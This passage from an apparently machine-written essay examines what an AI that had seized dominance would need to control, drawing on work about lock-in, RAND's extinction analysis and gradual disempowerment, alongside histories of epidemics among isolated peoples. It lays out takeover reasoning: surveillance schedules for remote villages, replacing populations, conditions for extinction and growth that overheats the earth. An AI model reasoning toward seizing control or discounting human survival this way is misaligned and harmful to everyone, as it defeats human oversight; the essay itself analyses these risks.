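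Neither study included people without internet access. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited English speakers through an online survey service, and Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters by email. The studies also didn't ask anyone to do something as hard as informing on a cousin. For an AI working through village helpers, the open conversation is probably the better guide, because the AI could pay the elder to sit down and talk. But it would have to keep talking to him, because the effect of one conversation fades.

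### Slow institutions and slow learning

Some researchers doubt that any AI would gain this much power so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, many American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

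On this view, intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI system gains power only when people give it access to important decisions, which they will do only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment doesn't refute this, since people give small sums to charity willingly.

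Assuming dominance removes a large part of their argument, because a dominant AI that nobody could refuse wouldn't need a regulator's approval or a hospital's trust. Their essay also leaves out military AI, the kind most relevant to enforcement. Binder expects slow adoption to delay an automated economy by only a few years, because AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. That sounds right for factories that software can run and robots can staff, but it is less convincing for work that depends on particular people in particular places.

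The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes limits that don't depend on anyone's permission. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and an AI has to learn it by doing the work, often separately in each place. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. A robot constable in the farmer's valley would have to learn which paths flood, which dogs bite and who is likely to be lying, and some of this would be useless in the next valley. It could learn faster than the cars did if its owner didn't care how many people it hurt while learning.

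## How much reach dominance requires and who is harmed without being seen

A dominant AI would probably have the resources to watch everyone, but whether it would need to depends on what it wants. Staying in power may take much less, and the AI might never need a robot to police a remote farming valley.

### What a dominant AI has to prevent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) think that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could keep it for millions of years, given artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They also assume that the institution can make any number of AI workers that reliably share its goals, which is a strong assumption.

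If such workers held every essential job, people couldn't bring down the institution by refusing to cooperate, so opponents would have to attack it. The institution would then have to prevent only a few things, of which Finnveden and colleagues name three: building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power of similar strength, and leaving to settle parts of space that the institution doesn't control. Settlement would stop mattering once the institution had claimed those parts itself.

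They expect a rival army to be easy to spot, because it would have to overcome an enormous military lead. An attacker would also have to cause destruction worldwide, since the institution could keep copies of everything important in many places. They are least sure about hacking, which might do more damage to a centralised system than to a divided one. They describe their whole estimate of the minimum control needed as speculative.

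Censorship might also be unnecessary, since nobody could persuade loyal AI workers to change sides. Finnveden and colleagues say the institution might still need it if some arguments could alter the AI workers' goals, or if the institution relied on an older, more predictable kind of AI and feared that somebody would build a better one.

Almost everything in the farmer's life falls outside these concerns. An AI whose only goal was to stay in power wouldn't need to know her name, tax her beans or overrule the elder about water. But this is only the minimum dominance requires, and the AI might reach further to take her land or to help her. Since it would have the resources to watch everyone, it might do so for a fairly weak reason.

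### Whether an unseen group could become a threat

The Mongols are a good reason for a ruler to worry about people in remote places. In 1200 they were divided among rival clans of herders, and the rulers of northern China played the steppe peoples off against one another. By 1279 the Mongols ruled all of China.

But they fought with horses they had bred and bows they had made. A group that wanted to fight a dominant AI would need electronics, metals and fuel from factories that the AI controlled. The AI could therefore watch the materials and leave most people alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency already tracks nuclear material in a similar way. Iraq avoided this tracking by running a secret nuclear programme away from its declared sites, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. But that programme employed thousands of people and bought equipment abroad,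 so it left many traces for anyone able to search the whole country.

A much smaller group can be dangerous, but it still needs money and supplies. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was a registered religious organisation with trained scientists and its own companies. The farmer's neighbours have no such resources, but they might shelter someone who does.

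Osama bin Laden lived for about five years in a large house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, with no telephone or internet connection. American agents found the house by tracking a courier, and they thought it odd that such an expensive place had no phone line. In the farmer's valley, where hardly anybody has a phone, a house without one wouldn't look suspicious.

Even a tiny risk adds up over a long enough time. Suppose an AI leaves 830,000 villages unwatched, roughly the number beyond any mobile network, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a serious threat. The chance of at least one threat is then about 0.08 percent in any year, but 56 percent over a thousand years. Over a million years, the AI should expect about 830 threats. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, but the calculation shows why an AI with very long plans might watch villages that a human government would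 ignore.

It wouldn't have to look all the time. If a group needs *b* years to get from the first visible sign to a finished weapon, and the AI needs *r* years to respond, it has to check at least every

*b* − *r* years.

With *b* = 5 and *r* = 1, a drone could fly over every four years and look for new power lines, buildings or roads. This wouldn't work against a threat with no visible signs, such as malicious software written on a laptop. An AI that feared such a threat might search every house, or decide that removing the people was easier. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a dominant institution could in principle replace the whole population with loyal AI, though they call this "wildly beyond the requirements for stability".

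### Diseases that arrived before the settlers

Even if the AI considered the farmer harmless, its actions elsewhere could still hurt them. In 1620 English colonists built Plymouth on the site of Patuxet, a Wampanoag village where an epidemic had killed nearly everyone a few years earlier. Nobody has firmly identified the disease, but European fishermen or traders probably brought it, without a list of who lived in Patuxet or any plan to empty the village.

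According to many histories, smallpox also reached the Inca empire before the Spanish did and killed the emperor, Huayna Capac, in the 1520s, several years before Francisco Pizarro's conquest. Some historians doubt that his cause of death can be determined from the sources.

Scholars disagree much more about the total number of deaths. Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns got some of the highest figures by multiplying later, recorded populations by 20 or 25, which assumes that at least 95 percent of people had died. Critics objected that his method assumed the losses it was meant to measure. Many recent estimates put the 1492 population at around 50 to 60 million and suggest that it fell by perhaps 90 percent by 1600.

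Historians also dispute what share of the deaths disease caused. In 1514, the Spanish counted only about 26,000 native Taíno on Hispaniola, four years before the island's first recorded smallpox epidemic. Forced labour, hunger and violence probably explain much of the decline before the epidemic, although unrecorded diseases may have contributed. The historian Paul Kelton argues that smallpox spread widely in what is now the southeastern United States only in the 1690s, when the English trade in Indigenous slaves connected many villages. If he is right, disease could reach people no settler had met, but it often depended on routes opened by the settlers' trade.

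Records from the Amazon are better. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that killed over 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. In the median epidemic, 18 percent of a population of 180 died within a year. The average was 25 percent, and the worst epidemic killed 97 percent.

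Isolation made the diseases deadlier. In a city of more than about 250,000 people, measles never disappears, so most people catch it as children and are then immune. In a village, it infects nearly everyone and dies out. By the time it returns, decades later, the survivors of the first outbreak may be dead and hardly anyone is immune. When everyone is ill at once, nobody can fetch food or look after the children.

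Some researchers think genetic differences also made Indigenous Amazonians more vulnerable. Walker and colleagues couldn't test this directly, but death rates fell quickly over the twentieth century, which suggests that immunity, medical care and living conditions mattered a lot.

They note that disease can pass along a chain of neighbouring peoples to one that has never met an outsider. However, they found only three epidemics that had clearly spread to several societies, all in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil. Other epidemics may have died out because the villages were small and far apart, or the records may have missed their spread between societies. The farmer's weekly market would make her valley easier for a disease to reach.

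### People without contact today

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 peoples or groups, in ten countries, that avoid contact with outsiders. About 95 percent of them are in the Amazon. Logging threatens nearly 65 percent of the groups, mining more than 40 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent. Survival International warns that almost half could be wiped out within ten years. This is its own judgement, and it campaigns for these peoples, but it also draws on long-standing relationships with their Indigenous neighbours.

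Survival International also states that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. The average of 25 percent in Walker and colleagues' data is for a single epidemic, so the two figures need not conflict. If each epidemic kills a quarter of the people and there are no births, six epidemics kill 82 percent (1 − 0.75<sup>6</sup>). The recorded epidemics came about seven years apart on average, so six would take around 35 years.

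Some peoples declined much faster. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports that the Nambikwara lost 90 percent of their population in the eight years to 1956. So 80 percent is believable for the worst past cases, but it looks too high for a typical case now. Walker and colleagues' data include only four epidemics since 2000, all of which killed less than 5 percent.

Much of the population loss can happen before anyone makes peaceful contact. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) cites estimates that Indigenous populations in twentieth-century Brazil had once been over five times larger than they were when sustained contact began. Loggers, miners and drug traffickers had brought disease and violence, or driven people off their land, before officials were there to record it.

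The same study used satellite images to follow the gardens of eight isolated groups for 10 to 14 years. Only one group, with about 400 people, was both large and growing. The other seven each seemed to have fewer than 120. The people of one Yanomamö village abandoned it in late 2014, and the researchers didn't know where they had gone. Gold miners were working nearby. The images showed that the village's garden was overgrown, but the researchers couldn't tell from them whether the villagers were still alive.

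Better images wouldn't necessarily keep uncontacted people safe. The Peruvian government knows about the Mashco Piro, a group of around 750 people, but has blocked a proposal to protect their territory (Heath, 2026, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory*).

### Whether anyone would survive

People in remote places are also central to a debate about human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes an analysis he and two colleagues did at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for national security work. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed.

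The numbers partly support this. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 830,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It couldn't rule out extinction through disease or extreme climate change, but judged that either would be immensely difficult to bring about and couldn't happen by accident. Communities that isolated themselves would be a particular obstacle to extinction by pandemic.

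According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. These are serious obstacles for an AI that humans can still stop. A dominant AI would already control the physical systems and wouldn't need to hide. If it also had machines to maintain its machines, the goal would be the only remaining requirement.

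Critics who study existential risk reply that an AI in control wouldn't need to kill everyone in one event, because it could keep looking for survivors for centuries. They add that taking control usually requires few deaths. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Dutch army was already losing, and a government's surrender doesn't give the victor records of everyone in remote areas.

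The point about time is stronger, but it assumes that the AI wants every last person dead and keeps both that goal and its control for as long as the search takes. Survivors could also multiply in that time. A group of fifty growing by 2 percent a year would number about 360 after a century, but they would then need more fields and be easier to find.

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI might not have to look for survivors in remote places. It could ignore them because they posed no threat, while its industry grew until the earth was no longer habitable. For example, it might cover the land with factories and power plants, whose waste heat would warm the planet.

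A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would pass 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight after six years and exceed all of it after thirteen. All this energy ends up as heat, so the farmer's crops would fail long before the thirteenth year, whether or not the AI knew she grew any.

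This argument assumes that growth continues for many doublings and that much of it happens on earth, using energy from sources other than the sunlight that already falls here. It also assumes that the AI cares too little about people to leave them room, though not that it wants to kill them. AISafety.info accepts that people might survive if the AI cared "just a little bit". The earth receives less than one part in two billion of the sun's output, so an AI that could build in space would give up very little by sparing the earth, but it would still need some reason to do so.

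### Prices, land and clinics

People outside the formal economy could also lose a great deal without any AI seizing power, if companies and governments gradually stopped needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an extreme version in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some of the goods people need to live. Kulveit and colleagues don't single out informal workers, but their argument fairly clearly applies to them.

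The farmer has some protection because she produces most of what she uses. Suppose a fifth of her household's consumption comes from shops, while the language tutor buys everything. If prices triple, the tutor needs three times as much income, and the farmer only 1.4 times as much (0.8 + 0.2 × 3). She might gain if the price of beans rises too, unless her customers in town have lost their wages and can't pay it.

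She is vulnerable mainly because she has no title to her land. This matters little while nobody else wants two acres in the hills. If mines or power plants made the valley valuable, the government could sell her land without her consent, and the buyer wouldn't have to know she existed. Most informal workers don't have land to fall back on. A cleaner or street trader depends on customers with money, so she could lose her income if AI took their jobs, even if no machine could do hers.

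The government doesn't tax the farmer, but she uses a road and perhaps a school and a vaccination campaign. It might let these decline if it no longer needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers elsewhere. She could manage without the road for a while, but a child who missed a measles vaccination would be at risk the next time somebody brought measles back from market.

The Matsés people of the Peruvian Amazon already face something like this combination. Mongabay's *Drought and state neglect deepen health crisis for Peru's recently contacted Matsés* (2026) describes severe disease outbreaks in their communities and a worsening drought driven by climate change. The emissions behind the drought came mostly from people who had never heard of the Matsés, but somebody would have to go there to treat the sick.

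### Why help usually needs more knowledge than harm

An AI trying to help the Matsés or the farmer would need to learn more than one that was indifferent to them. It would have to find them, learn what they needed, deliver it and get them to accept it. If each step worked 80 percent of the time, help would reach only 41 percent of people (0.8<sup>4</sup>). A drought affects everyone in the valley without any of these steps. In Jharkhand, identity checks cut off food even from people the government was supposed to feed.

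A recent encounter in Brazil shows how hard it can be to know what people need. In November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a government post in the state of Maranhão. They apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, thinks habitat destruction was the likely reason, but ABC News reports that the reason remains unclear. Leaving the Awá alone could be fatal if they were hungry, but sending a team after them could give them influenza when they had only wanted yams that day.

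Brazil's policy is to protect isolated groups without encouraging contact. In their satellite study, Walker and colleagues call the general policy of leaving such groups alone misguided, and recommend contact with groups that aren't growing, provided doctors can stay for the long term. Kim Hill, who worked on both studies, was with several Amazonian peoples within weeks of first contact. When outsiders gave constant medical care and food, one person out of 25 died in one band of the Ache people of Paraguay, and none out of 35 died in another. But when missionaries who had been looking after the Yora in Peru went on leave, dozens died within a few weeks.

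The two sides also disagree about what isolated people want. Walker and colleagues report that people they interviewed after contact had stayed away mainly because they feared extermination and slavery, though they also wanted to trade for steel tools. Survival International regards isolation as a deliberate choice and quotes an Awá man who would tell his uncontacted relatives that the outside world has nothing for them. All these accounts come from people who are no longer isolated, so they may not reflect what those still in isolation want.

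A benevolent AI could avoid some of these dangers. A clean machine can't catch influenza and doesn't need leave. It could put yams at the edge of the forest and see whether anyone took them. But if no one did, it would have trouble telling whether people weren't hungry or were afraid of the machine.

Some kinds of help, like the harm from a drought, can reach people without anyone identifying them. An AI could protect the Awá's forest by stopping loggers, whose trucks and chainsaws are much easier to detect than people on foot. Eradicating smallpox required extensive searching, including visits to roughly 100 million homes in India, but it now protects everyone, including people no doctor has ever met.

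Large projects often cause untargeted harm as a side effect, but untargeted help usually happens only when someone intends it. An AI could keep measles out of the farmer's valley by vaccinating everyone in the market town, but it could help with her school fees only if she told it about them.
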